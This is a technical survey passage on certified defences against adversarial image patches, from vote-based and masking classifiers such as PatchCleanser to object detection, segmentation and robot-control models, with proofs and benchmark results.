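The transformer can also skip the blank area. Smoothed ViT attaches each square's position to it, then drops the squares that are completely blank. With squares of 16×16 pixels, a 19-pixel band touches two or three of the 14 columns, so the transformer processes 28 or 42 squares instead of 196. Accuracy on the bands barely changes. The votes also stay separate, because the transformer classifies each band in its own run, and a patch elsewhere in the image is never part of that run's input.

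On ImageNet, a smoothed ResNet-50 took 149.5 seconds to process 1,024 images, and a transformer of similar size took 14.0 seconds. Using only every tenth band reduced the time for a larger transformer, ViT-B, to 3.2 seconds, about five times as long as an ordinary ResNet-50. ViT-B then had 68.3% clean accuracy and 36.9% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 69.3% and 38.3% when it used every band.

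Salman and colleagues also tried bands 37 pixels wide, which raise Δ from 50 to 68, so the lead must exceed 136 of the 224 votes instead of 100. Certified accuracy stayed almost the same, at 38.2%, but clean accuracy rose to 73.2%. The wider bands made the votes accurate enough to compensate for the larger number a patch could change.

### Why small views reduce accuracy

The table below gives ImageNet results, in percent, for a single square patch covering about 2% of the pixels. The figures for de-randomized smoothing, PatchGuard and Smoothed ViT come from their developers. Those for Clipped BagNet come from the tests in *PatchGuard*, and those for BagCert come from its original paper, as quoted by Salman and colleagues.

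| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5 | 7.1 |
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.6 | 13.9 |
| BagCert | 45.3 | 22.9 |
| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| Smoothed ViT, 19-pixel bands | 69.3 | 38.3 |
| Smoothed ViT, 37-pixel bands | 73.2 | 38.2 |

An undefended ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean images correctly, and an undefended ViT-B 81.8%. All the defences lose accuracy because a small piece of an image often doesn't show what the object is. A tile may contain only grass or sky, or fur that could belong to many animals. In their survey of certified defences, Xiang and colleagues describe this as a fundamental conflict, because limiting each vote to a small part of the image keeps the patch out of most votes but also excludes useful information.

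The best size for the pieces depends on the image and the patch. In PatchGuard's tests on CIFAR-10 with an 8×8 patch, reducing the receptive field from 33×33 to 9×9 pixels (measured after enlarging the images to 192×192) lowered clean accuracy from 87.9% to 75.0% but raised certified accuracy from 20.6% to 37.5%. On ImageNette with a 2% patch, the same change lowered both clean accuracy, from 96.3% to 91.8%, and certified accuracy, from 86.0% to 82.8%.

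Salman and colleagues warn that accuracy may suffer when the useful information comes from only a small part of the image. A stop sign 20 pixels wide, for example, appears in at most 20 + 19 − 1 = 38 of the 224 bands. Even if all 38 vote correctly, the other 186 bands can outvote them without any attack, and 38 votes can't give the lead of more than 100 needed for a certificate. A system could crop the image around the sign first, but it would then depend on an object detector that an attacker might also fool.

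### Keeping the correct label among the top answers

Some applications show the user several answers. For example, a shopping app that identifies a product from a photo may list five candidates. A useful guarantee for such applications is that the correct label stays among the top k.

Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard can certify robustness to a patch, but they compare the correct label with each rival separately and assume that the attacker can give all Δ votes to every rival. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, this amounts to 999Δ votes. A real patch can change only Δ votes in total, which the attacker has to divide among the rivals.

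Zhou and colleagues' method, CostCert, takes this into account. For each patch position, it sets aside the votes that the patch touches and counts the rest. Let a₀ be the number of untouched votes for the correct label, and suppose that every rival has fewer. To push the correct label out of the top k, the attacker must bring at least k rivals up to a₀. The cheapest way is to choose the k strongest rivals, with untouched votes a₁, …, a_k, at a cost of

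C = (a₀ − a₁) + … + (a₀ − a_k).

If C > Δ for every patch position, the correct label stays in the top k. If some rivals already have at least a₀ votes, the attacker needs to add votes to that many fewer rivals.

In Zhou and colleagues' example, 17 pieces of an image give 9 votes to "panda", 4 to "dog" and 4 to "cat". A patch touches three pieces that had voted for "panda", which leaves 6, 4 and 4 untouched votes. If "panda" is compared with each rival separately, either rival could receive all three of the attacker's votes and rise to 7, so this method guarantees only that "panda" is in the top three. But the attacker would need four votes to lift both rivals even to 6, so "panda" is sure to stay in the top two.

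Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet with a 2% patch, using the same vision transformer for each. CostCert kept the correct label in the top five for 66.4% of images, compared with 62.2% for PatchGuard. Its clean top-five accuracy was also higher, at 87.7% compared with 85.1%. When only the top prediction counted, PatchGuard's masking certified more images, 43.5% compared with 41.0%.

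CostCert's advantage over PatchGuard grows with the size of the patch. A 96×96 patch touches 96 + 19 − 1 = 114 of the 224 bands, more than half, so an attacker can always give one chosen rival a majority. At this patch size, PatchGuard certified no images, even for the top five or ten labels. CostCert still certified between 29.9% and 57.3%, depending on the dataset and whether k was 5 or 10. To push a label out of the top five, the attacker has to share the 114 votes among five rivals. If those rivals have no untouched votes, 23 untouched votes for the correct label are enough to keep it in the top five, because giving each rival 23 would take 5 × 23 = 115 votes. A top-five guarantee doesn't help a car that has to act on a single reading of a sign.

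## Masking every position where a patch could be

Masking hides much less of the image than voting, in which each vote is based on only a small part of it. The defender makes many copies of the image and blanks out a different region in each, so that at least one copy is free of the patch. The defender then has to work out which copy that is.

### Minority Reports: looking for a block that the patch can't reach

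*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to detect attacks. For a 5×5 patch on a 28×28 image of a handwritten digit, the defence moves a 7×7 grey mask across the image one pixel at a time. The mask has 22 possible positions in each direction, so the classifier labels 22² = 484 masked copies. The defence then arranges these labels in a grid by mask position.

The mask is two pixels wider than the patch, so at three neighbouring positions in each direction it hides the patch completely. Wherever the patch is, there is therefore a 3×3 block of the grid that it can't affect. The basic version of the defence works as follows:

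1. It examines every 3×3 block. If all nine labels agree, the block votes for that label. Otherwise it abstains.
2. If all the votes are for the same label, the system returns that label.
3. If two or more labels receive votes, the system raises an alarm.

The block that the patch can't reach normally votes for the correct label. If the attack also produces votes for a wrong label, the system raises an alarm; otherwise, it returns the correct label. Requiring nine labels to agree reduces false alarms. On a clean image, a mask may hide an important detail and cause an isolated error, but nine neighbouring masks are less likely to cause the same error.

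The certificate follows from the same reasoning. If every block of a clean image votes for the correct label y, a patch leaves at least one of these votes unchanged. The system therefore either returns y or raises an alarm, even if the attacker controls all the other labels. If a single block abstains, the proof fails, because the attacker could place the patch where it affects every block except that one and change all the other votes.

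The full version is more tolerant. It averages the classifier's confidence over eight of the nine copies, ignoring the lowest, and counts a vote if the average reaches a threshold. A lower threshold certifies more images but causes more false alarms. On CIFAR-10 with a 5×5 patch, McCoyd and colleagues certified 43.8% of images at a clean accuracy of 92.4%, 62.1% at 90.6%, and 77.6% at 78.8%. They had trained the classifier on images with a random square blanked out, and the defence worked very poorly without this training.

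An alarm doesn't show which label is correct. If most masked copies of a digit are labelled "3" but a small cluster is labelled "5", the digit may be a 5 with a patch that makes the classifier read it as a 3, or it may be a clean 3 that the classifier misreads when the mask covers one particular stroke.

### PatchCleanser's second round of masking

PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues, resolves such disagreements by masking the image a second time. If the first mask hides the patch, adding another should not change the label. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks will hide it, and the label should change.

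Let M be a set of masks such that every possible patch fits entirely inside at least one of them, and write x ⊙ m for the image x with mask m applied. The algorithm is:

1. Classify x ⊙ m for every mask m in M. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. For each mask m that gave a different label, classify x ⊙ m ⊙ m′ for every m′ in M. If adding a second mask never changes the label that m gave, return that label.
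3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

Suppose a patch on a picture of a dog makes the classifier answer "cat" for most of the masked copies, "dog" for one and "fox" for another. A simple vote over the copies would return "cat". The algorithm instead adds a second mask to the copies labelled "dog" and "fox". The first mask on the "fox" copy doesn't hide the patch, so the label changes to "dog" when the second mask does, and the algorithm rejects "fox". The first mask on the "dog" copy hides the patch, so the label stays "dog" wherever the second mask goes, and the algorithm returns "dog".

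### Why correct answers on every pair of masks guarantee recovery

Let f be the classifier and x a clean image with true label y. The guarantee requires that

f(x ⊙ m ⊙ m′) = y for every pair of masks m and m′ in M,

including pairs in which both masks are the same. If this holds, the algorithm returns y for every attacked image x′ that the threat model allows.

To prove this, let m* be a mask that hides the whole patch. The images x and x′ differ only inside the patch, so x′ ⊙ m* and x ⊙ m* are identical, and they remain identical if another mask is added to both. The condition above therefore gives

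f(x′ ⊙ m*) = y and f(x′ ⊙ m* ⊙ m) = y for every m in M.

The algorithm can end in three ways:

- **It returns a label in step 1.** All the masks led to the same label, and m* led to y, so the label is y.
- **It returns a label in step 2.** Some mask m led to the same label with every second mask. One of those second masks was m*, and the pair m and m* leads to y, so the label is y.
- **It reaches step 3.** If the most common label were wrong, m* would have been one of the masks tested in step 2, because it led to y. It would have passed the test, and the algorithm would have stopped there. The most common label must therefore be y.

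The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so PatchCleanser can use any classifier. The proof also holds regardless of how many copies the attacker controls. A developer can check the condition on a clean, labelled image without simulating an attack.

### The masks for a 32×32 patch

Moving the mask one pixel at a time would take too many predictions on a 224×224 image. PatchCleanser instead uses fewer, larger masks. For an image of width n, a patch of width p and k masks along each axis, Xiang and colleagues set the step s between masks and the mask width w to

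s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and w = p + s − 1.

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the step is ⌈193 / 6⌉ = 33 and the width is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last moved back to end at the edge of the image. A mask that starts at pixel i hides every patch whose left edge is anywhere from i to i + 32. The first mask covers left edges from 0 to 32, the second from 33 to 65, and so on up to 192, the last possible position.

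Six positions in each direction give 36 masks. There are 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks and 36 pairs of a mask with itself, so certifying an image takes 666 predictions. Each mask hides about 8% of the image, so two together hide up to about 16%.

With these masks and a vision transformer, PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for the undefended transformer, and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. Clean accuracy falls so little because the masks leave at least 84% of the image visible, and because a few wrong labels in the first round usually don't change the final answer. If the most common first-round label for a clean image is correct, the final answer is wrong only when the classifier repeats a wrong first-round label under every second mask.

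The choice of classifier affects certified accuracy more than clean accuracy. With a ResNet, PatchCleanser had 81.6% clean accuracy, 2.3 points below the transformer, but its certified accuracy was 9.1 points lower, at 53.0%. Certification requires the classifier to be right on all 666 masked copies, so it must classify images accurately when regions are missing. Xiang and colleagues trained their classifiers on images with two 128×128 squares blanked out at random.

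Larger patches need larger masks. With the number of masks fixed at 36, certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a 64×64 patch and 20.5% for a 112×112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image. Clean accuracy was still above 80% for the 112×112 patch, so a defender can allow for a larger patch than expected without losing much accuracy on ordinary images.

### Certified detection with masks

Detection needs only one round of masking. Suppose the classifier labels a clean image correctly under each of the 36 masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, the mask that hides it still gives the correct label. So either all 36 labels are correct, or they disagree and the system raises an alarm.

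Certifying detection therefore takes 36 correct predictions instead of 666, and the masks hide at most 8% of each copy instead of 16%. When Xiang and colleagues applied Minority Reports to the same transformer with the same masks, it certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images, 12 percentage points more than PatchCleanser.

This rule lowers accuracy on clean images. The system returns a label only if all the copies agree, so the images it labels correctly without an alarm are exactly those it can certify. Its clean accuracy is therefore also 74.3%, about 10 points lower than PatchCleanser's. A more tolerant rule can reduce false alarms, but when Xiang and colleagues tuned Minority Reports to a clean accuracy of about 84%, its certified accuracy fell to about 60%. At that setting it was no better than PatchCleanser, which also recovers the label.

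ViP, which uses vision transformers for both detection and recovery, had 74.6% accuracy for detection, both clean and certified, in a comparison by Xiang and colleagues. ScaleCert, which detects a patch through the most important neurons in a network's shallow layers, had 58.5% clean and 55.4% certified accuracy. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the detection method from that of the classifier. ViP's advantage may come largely from the transformer, since Minority Reports does almost as well when it uses one.

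### What the extra predictions cost

PatchCleanser shows why the best-performing certified defences need 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended model. A clean image needs 36 predictions if all the labels agree, and each mask that leads to a different label can add as many as 35 more. Xiang and colleagues measured 672 milliseconds per image on a single graphics card. They tested settings with as few as four masks, and at the fast end of that range PatchCleanser took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy dropped from 62.2% to 44.3%. Fewer masks have to be larger, and with four, the formula above makes each one 128 pixels wide, which hides a third of the image.

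PatchCURE, by Xiang and colleagues, reduces the cost by masking partway through the network. It splits a vision transformer with 12 layers into two parts:

1. The first part processes the image once. Its squares exchange information only within small groups, so a patch can't affect the whole feature map.
2. PatchCURE then applies the two rounds of masking to the resulting feature map instead of the image. Only the second part of the network has to run again for each mask.

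The masks have to cover every feature that the patch could have affected. If each group of pixels is a vertical strip 32 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch can touch two of the seven strips, or 29% of the features. If each group is a 32×32-pixel square, the patch can touch four of 49, or 8%. Smaller groups leave more of the feature map intact, but they limit what the first part of the network can learn from the image.

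The position of the split determines the speed. If all 12 layers are in the first part, the second part is only averaging and a simple classifier, so repeating it dozens of times takes very little computation. If the split comes before the first layer, PatchCURE masks the image itself and works much like PatchCleanser.

The table shows ImageNet results from Xiang and colleagues for one patch covering 2% of the image. All the certificates are for recovery, and the speeds are for one workstation graphics card. "Strips" and "blocks" refer to PatchCURE's groups of 224×32 and 32×32 pixels.

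| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ViT-B | 83.7 | 0 | 191.7 |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5 | 7.1 | 181.5 |
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.4 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| BagCert | 45.3 | 22.7 | 181.4 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6 | 26.0 | 177.4 |
| Smoothed ViT, fastest | 67.3 | 33.0 | 20.5 |
| Smoothed ViT, most robust | 73.2 | 38.2 | 0.8 |
| ViP, most robust | 75.8 | 40.4 | 0.8 |
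| PatchCleanser, fastest | 82.0 | 55.1 | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust | 82.5 | 61.1 | 2.1 |
| PatchCURE, strips, split after layer 12 | 78.3 | 44.2 | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, strips, split after layer 6 | 81.8 | 47.5 | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, blocks, split before layer 1 | 82.5 | 61.6 | 2.0 |

PatchCleanser's accuracy is slightly lower here than in its original paper because the classifier was trained on less data. Its most robust version is about 90 times slower than the undefended transformer. The fastest PatchCURE version listed runs at almost the same speed as the undefended model. It certifies a larger share of images than any of the voting methods, but 17 percentage points less than PatchCleanser. It is also the version most sensitive to larger patches, because its strips run the full height of the image.

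The choice of groups affects certified accuracy more than the position of the split does. With strips, splitting after layer 6 instead of layer 12 makes PatchCURE more than five times slower and raises certified accuracy by only 3.3 points. Even a split before the first layer gives only 47.8% with strips, compared with 61.6% with blocks.

### Can one round of masking recover the label?

CertMask uses a single round of masking, with the masks arranged so that at least K of them hide each possible patch. If the labels predicted for the masked images all agree, it returns that label. If they disagree, it returns the label that appears exactly K times, or the most common label if there is none. With n masks, this takes n predictions, whereas PatchCleanser can need a number that grows with n². *CertMask* reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch, with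 the certified accuracy 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

Linear growth doesn't make CertMask cheaper here, because it uses many more masks. With K = 3 × 2, an image of width L, masks of width w and a patch of width p, the number of masks is

N = ⌈3L / (w − p)⌉ × ⌈2L / (w − p)⌉.

For this result, L was 224, w was 48 and p was 32, which gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser applies its 36 masks singly and in pairs, which gives at most 666 different masked images. *CertMask* reports no running times.

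PatchCleanser also has a version whose computation grows linearly with the number of masks. When two masks lead to different labels, it applies both masks together and discards a mask whose label doesn't match the result. It repeats this until only one label is left. If every pair of masks leads to the correct label on the clean image, it never discards the mask that hides the patch. Xiang and colleagues report that this version has the same certified accuracy as the original and slightly lower clean accuracy.

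A more serious problem is that CertMask's theorems prove only that enough masks hide the patch, not that the voting rule returns the correct label. If exactly six masks hide the patch and a seventh hides enough of it to stop the attack, the correct label appears seven times instead of six. The rule then falls back on the most common label, which may be the attacker's.

Changing the voting rule wouldn't solve this. Suppose the six masks that cover one spot lead to "dog" and all the others lead to "cat". The picture may show a dog with a patch at that spot, or a cat with a patch somewhere else that makes the classifier answer "dog" for those six copies. The labels are identical in both cases, so no rule based on them alone can be right each time. PatchCleanser needs its second round to tell such cases apart.

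If a classifier is right on every copy of an image with one mask, that guarantees detection but not recovery. CertMask's 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Minority Reports certified for detection, and may be better understood as a detection result. Some of CertMask's other figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports a certified accuracy of 62% with masks 120 pixels wide, but about 66.8% against a 130-pixel patch, which would need even wider masks.

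### What a certificate means after deployment

Certified accuracy is measured on clean, labelled test images and doesn't guarantee the answer for a new image. Images from a camera in use have no labels, and some may already contain a patch.

*CrossCert* addresses the alarms that an attacker can force under certified detection by running two certified recovery defences and comparing their labels. If a clean image has a recovery certificate from both, a patch can't change either label, so the defences keep agreeing and the system returns the correct label without an alarm. This guarantee is stronger than recovery or detection alone, but fewer images qualify for it, and it also starts from an image known to be clean.

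Ideally, a system could compute a certificate for each image it receives, whether or not that image contains a patch. The certificate would prove that no change to any single patch-sized region could alter the label. Restoring the original pixels under a patch is one such change, so the label would have to match the one the system would have given the original scene. The label could then be wrong only if the system would also have mislabelled the scene without the patch.

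The vote-margin certificate can do this, because a large enough lead on the received image rules out any change by one patch, but voting lowers clean accuracy. PatchCleanser's certificate can't do it for a successful attack. Without a true label to compare with, the obvious version of the check is whether every pair of masks leads to the same label as the unmasked image. *MRCert* contains a proof that this always fails when the original image was certified and the patch has changed the classifier's answer:

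1. Let x be the original image, x′ the patched one and m* a mask that hides the patch.
2. Since x was certified, f(x′ ⊙ m*) = f(x ⊙ m*) = f(x).
3. Since the attack changed the answer, f(x′) ≠ f(x).
4. The label with m* applied therefore differs from the label without a mask, so x′ fails the check.

PatchCleanser still returns the correct label for x′, but users cannot tell from the certificate that this label is reliable. The check can pass when the image is clean or the patch had no effect, but not when the attack fooled the classifier.

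MRCert solves this by using up to four masks. The received image may already contain one patch, and a certificate for it has to allow for another. Hiding both takes two masks, and checking the result takes more. MRCert handles the image as follows:

1. If no pair of masks changes the label, it returns that label. It issues a certificate if no set of three masks changes the label either.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a mask that leads to a label which two further masks never change, and returns that label. It issues a certificate if three further masks never change it either.
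3. If it finds no such mask, it makes a best guess and issues no certificate.

If every combination of four masks gives the correct label on a clean image, MRCert can also certify every version of that image with one patch. One mask hides the patch, so the other three act on what is effectively the clean image.

On ImageNet, *MRCert* reports certifying 35.1% of images in this stronger sense for a patch 16 pixels wide, whereas PatchCURE certifies none. PatchCURE's zero follows from the proof above, since it uses the same two rounds of masking. The 35.1% isn't comparable with the figures in the table, because a 16×16 patch has a quarter of the usual area. The method could also require a lot of computation while in use, because with 36 masks the system would have to check 8,436 ways to add three further masks to the first, counting repeats. The guarantee assumes that the camera's image contains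 at most one patch.

### What lies outside the proofs

Every masking certificate depends on the patch fitting inside a mask. A patch 33 pixels wide that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 64. In the set of 36 masks described above, the first mask ends at pixel 63 and the second starts at pixel 33, so each leaves one column of the patch visible. The attack could still fail, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

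Two patches also break the guarantee unless one mask can hide both. A defender can cover this case by treating every combination of two masks as a single mask, but then has to check combinations of four to certify an image. With 36 masks, that means 82,251 combinations instead of 666. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% against two patches that each covered 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against one patch of the same total area.

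Square masks can fail to cover long, thin patches. No 64×64 mask can hide a strip 2 pixels high and 224 wide, even though the strip covers less than 1% of the image. To cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, Xiang and colleagues used masks based on six shapes, from 5×224 to 224×5 pixels. Certified accuracy on the 500 images was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when the patch had to be square. As with two patches, the defender has to anticipate the patch's shape and include masks for it.

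The last limit is the classifier's accuracy on masked images. If it gives a wrong answer on even one of the 666 masked copies, the image gets no certificate, although it may be clear to a person. PatchCleanser classifies 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly and certifies 62.1%, so about a fifth of all images are classified correctly but not certified.

Small objects are especially likely to do so, because a 64-pixel mask can completely hide a 20-pixel stop sign. The same may apply to objects that look like something else when partly hidden. With strips and a split after layer 6, PatchCURE had similar clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (96.8%) and on photographs of house numbers (95.7%). Xiang and colleagues report that its certified accuracy was 70.3% on CIFAR-10 but only 33.8% on the house numbers. One possible reason is that a partly hidden 8 can look like a 3, whereas a partly hidden truck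 usually still looks like a truck.

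## Guarantees for object boxes, pixel labels and robot actions

The certificates described so far protect a single label for the whole image. An object detector returns a list of boxes, and an attacker may only need to remove one. If an image shows a car and a pedestrian, a proof that the label "car" can't change doesn't rule out an attack that makes the detector miss the pedestrian.

A developer could run a certified classifier on every region of the image, but the more regions it classifies, the more mistakes it makes. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) classifies 41 × 41 = 1,681 overlapping windows of each image. A classifier that mistook 1% of background windows for objects would make about 17 mistakes in an empty scene, and the certified classifiers of the time were far less accurate than that.

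### DetectorGuard: an alarm for missing objects

DetectorGuard leaves the boxes to an ordinary detector and uses a robust classifier only to look for objects that the detector missed:

1. The ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4, draws its boxes.
2. BagNet, the network with small receptive fields described earlier, processes the image once. DetectorGuard sets negative local scores to zero and classifies each window of the resulting feature map as background or as one of the object classes.
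3. It adds each window's scores to every position in that window, takes the highest object score at each position, and marks the position if that score exceeds a threshold. The marks carry no labels, so confusing a bicycle with a motorbike does no harm.
4. It erases the marks inside the boxes from step 1. If the remaining marks form a large cluster, it raises an alarm. Otherwise it returns the boxes.

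If the robust classifier misses an object that the detector found, DetectorGuard keeps the box. Developers can therefore set a high threshold, which makes false alarms rare but means fewer objects get a certificate. On clean Pascal VOC photographs, DetectorGuard lowered YOLOv4's AP from 92.9 to 92.4 and gave false alarms on 4.0% of images.

To certify an object, the defender checks every possible patch position. A patch can affect only a limited number of BagNet's local scores, and no score can fall below zero, so the worst attack sets all the affected scores to zero. If the remaining scores still produce a cluster of marks inside the object's true box for every patch position, the attacker can avoid an alarm only by leaving some box over the object.

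DetectorGuard therefore guarantees that it will either raise an alarm or return a box that covers at least part of the object. The box may have the wrong label or even belong to something else. If a bus stands behind a pedestrian, the bus's box can erase the pedestrian's marks, and the guarantee still holds even though the detector missed the pedestrian.

### ObjectSeeker: detecting in half-images

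*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for alarms. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides, which gives 120 masked images. Any line that misses the patch leaves one side free of it, whatever the patch's shape or size. PatchCleanser, in contrast, needs masks that fit an expected patch. ObjectSeeker needs the patch's size and shape only for certification, because a proof applies only to a specified set of attacks.

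One object can produce dozens of boxes this way, many of them around only a part of it. ObjectSeeker also runs the detector on the whole image and drops a half-image box if more than 60% of its area lies inside a whole-image box with the same label. It groups the remaining half-image boxes by label and overlap, replaces each group with one box that covers them all, and returns these together with the whole-image boxes. If a patch hides an object from the detector in the whole image, ObjectSeeker has no whole-image box for that object, so it keeps the half-image boxes and the object still appears in the output.

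An attacker who knows this could try to create a misplaced whole-image box that absorbs the good ones. Let g be the object's true box, m a half-image box, b a whole-image box that absorbs it, and τ = 0.6 the share required for this. Writing |·| for area and m \ g for the part of m outside g, Xiang and colleagues prove that

|g ∩ b| / |g| > ( τ|m| − |m \ g| ) / |g|.

Suppose g is 100×100 pixels and the detector, seeing only the right half of the object, draws a 50×100 box m around that half. A box that absorbs m must contain more than 3,000 of m's 5,000 pixels, so it covers more than 30% of the object. Merging boxes can only increase the overlap. ObjectSeeker certifies an object if, for every patch position, some mask that hides the patch produces a box for which the right-hand side exceeds a chosen level T.

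### What a surviving box is worth

The main results use T = 0, so they guarantee only that some box with the correct label overlaps the object at least slightly. That box may also be far too large. Xiang and colleagues point out that a defence which raises alarms, like DetectorGuard, could meet this standard by outputting image-sized boxes of every class whenever it suspects an attack. A car could then detect that a pedestrian might be present but could not locate them. ObjectSeeker's accuracy on clean images prevents it from relying on this trick, because the researchers measure that accuracy in the usual way, which counts misplaced boxes as errors.

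They also tested a version that guarantees a usable box, meaning one that overlaps the true box enough to count as correct under AP@0.5. This guarantee works only for patches well away from the object. With the detector YOLOR, the version certified 48.3% of Pascal VOC objects, compared with 58.9% under the weaker standard.

The proofs for both defences cover hiding attacks but not appearing attacks. ObjectSeeker deliberately keeps boxes detected in only some of the masked images, which may help a false object survive. Xiang and Mittal suggest reclassifying each returned box with a robust classifier, but present this as an empirical defence.

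### Certified results by patch position

The table shows certified recall, the percentage of all labelled objects that have a certificate. Xiang and colleagues tested both defences with YOLOR and a square patch covering 1% of the image. They set the detector to find 80% of the objects in clean Pascal VOC images and 60% in COCO. "Far" means the patch is more than a tenth of the image away from the object, and "over" means it touches the object's box.

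| Defence | VOC far | VOC near | VOC over | COCO far | COCO near | COCO over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| ObjectSeeker, any label | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |
| ObjectSeeker, correct label | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |

Xiang and Mittal tested YOLOv4 with a 32×32 patch on 416×416 images and certified 24.6%, 18.6% and 7.5% of VOC objects for the three positions. On the KITTI driving images, the figures were 30.6%, 10.9% and 2.1%. Replacing YOLOv4 with a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on clean images hardly helped, so the robust classifier was the main limit.

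The standard threat model lets the attacker put the patch anywhere. Xiang and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker's certified recall under this model is the same as for patches over the object, so the relevant figure for VOC is 18.0%, not 58.9%.

Patches over the object are the hardest to defend against because removing the patch also removes part of the object. In a 600×600 image, a square patch covering 1% of the area is 60 pixels wide. If it lies in the middle of a 150-pixel-square object, 45 pixels remain visible on each side. A half-image mask that hides the patch also hides everything on one side of it, so the detector has to recognise the object from a strip at most 45 pixels wide. About 47% of COCO objects and 10% of VOC objects are smaller than the patch, so it can cover them completely.

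A far patch covers none of the object, so its size matters much less. When Xiang and colleagues enlarged the patch from 1% to 10% of the image, ObjectSeeker's results barely changed for far and near patches but fell for patches over the object.

They also tried two patches of 0.5% each on 200 VOC images, hiding them with pairs of masks. Certified recall was 51.7% for patches far from the object, 24.6% for patches near it and 5.1% for patches over it. They checked only one in 2,500 combinations of positions, so these figures are estimates rather than proven guarantees.

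ObjectSeeker needs 120 additional runs of the detector, while DetectorGuard needs one run of BagNet, which can run in parallel with the detector. ObjectSeeker is faster with fewer lines but certifies fewer objects. It certifies fewer than DetectorGuard when limited to less than about 20 times the computation of an undefended detector. Xiang and colleagues estimate that eight graphics cards and some further optimisation would cut ObjectSeeker's running time to 40 milliseconds per image.

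### A certificate for each pixel

A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as road, sky or person, so each pixel can have its own certificate. PatchCleanser's masks don't work directly, because the model also has to label the pixels behind the mask. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) solves this with demasked smoothing, in which a generative network repaints the masked areas before an ordinary segmentation model labels them.

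For certified recovery, demasked smoothing divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five copies. The first copy shows columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second shows columns 2, 7, 12, and the network repaints the rest. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it affects at most two copies. A majority vote over the five copies decides each pixel's label. If all five agree on a pixel's label in the clean image, at least three still agree under attack, so the patch can't change that label. More generally, if a patch can affect up to T copies, the method needs at least 2T + 1 copies.

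Certified detection hides only one column at a time. The columns overlap enough that, wherever a patch is placed, at least one mask covers it. The system returns the ordinary segmentation and raises an alarm at each pixel where the label from any masked copy differs from the ordinary one. The proof is the same as for detection with a classifier. If all the masked copies of a clean image give the ordinary label at a pixel, an attack that changes this label triggers an alarm at that pixel.

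On ADE20K, a collection of scenes with 150 kinds of object and surface, Yatsura and colleagues certified 63% of pixels for detection against a 1% patch and 46% for recovery against a 0.5% patch. Recovery is harder because each copy shows only about a fifth of the original image. Recovery also replaces the ordinary segmentation with the result of the vote, whereas detection leaves the segmentation unchanged but raises some false alarms.

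The percentages count pixels, so large areas such as sky and road affect them most. A distant pedestrian may fill only a few hundred pixels, and a repainting network given only a sliver of the pedestrian could easily replace the person with road. A high percentage of an image's pixels could therefore be certified even if none of the pedestrian's are.

### CertVLA: masking for robot actions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that a printed patch 18 centimetres square cut a robot arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The patches in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) got past most of the four existing defences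 the researchers tried.

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking to these models. Labels either match or differ, but two masked images will almost never produce exactly the same movement, so CertVLA needs a limit on how much the movements can differ. Each movement also changes the next camera images, so a guarantee for one decision doesn't cover the whole task.

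CertVLA uses a fixed set of masks such that every patch up to a stated size fits inside at least one. Each time the robot needs new movements, it works as follows:

1. It applies a mask i to the image and has the model propose a short sequence of movements, Aᵢ.
2. It adds each second mask j in turn, which gives Aᵢⱼ, and measures the difference d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ), averaged over the movements that the robot would carry out.
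3. It divides this by Qᵢⱼ, a typical large difference for the same two masks in clean episodes, because each pair of masks hides different parts of the scene. Lu and colleagues set Qᵢⱼ to the 95th percentile of these differences, which limits the influence of extreme values.
4. If d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) / Qᵢⱼ is at most τ for every j, the robot carries out Aᵢ and CertVLA certifies the decision. Otherwise it tries the next first mask.
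5. If no first mask passes, the robot carries out the movements with the lowest score found so far, without a certificate.

The movements within τQᵢⱼ of Aᵢ form the calibrated region. One of the second masks hides the patch, so the model's output with that mask is the same as without the attack. A certified movement is therefore always close to one that the patch did not influence. An episode (one attempt at a task) is certified if every decision in it passes.

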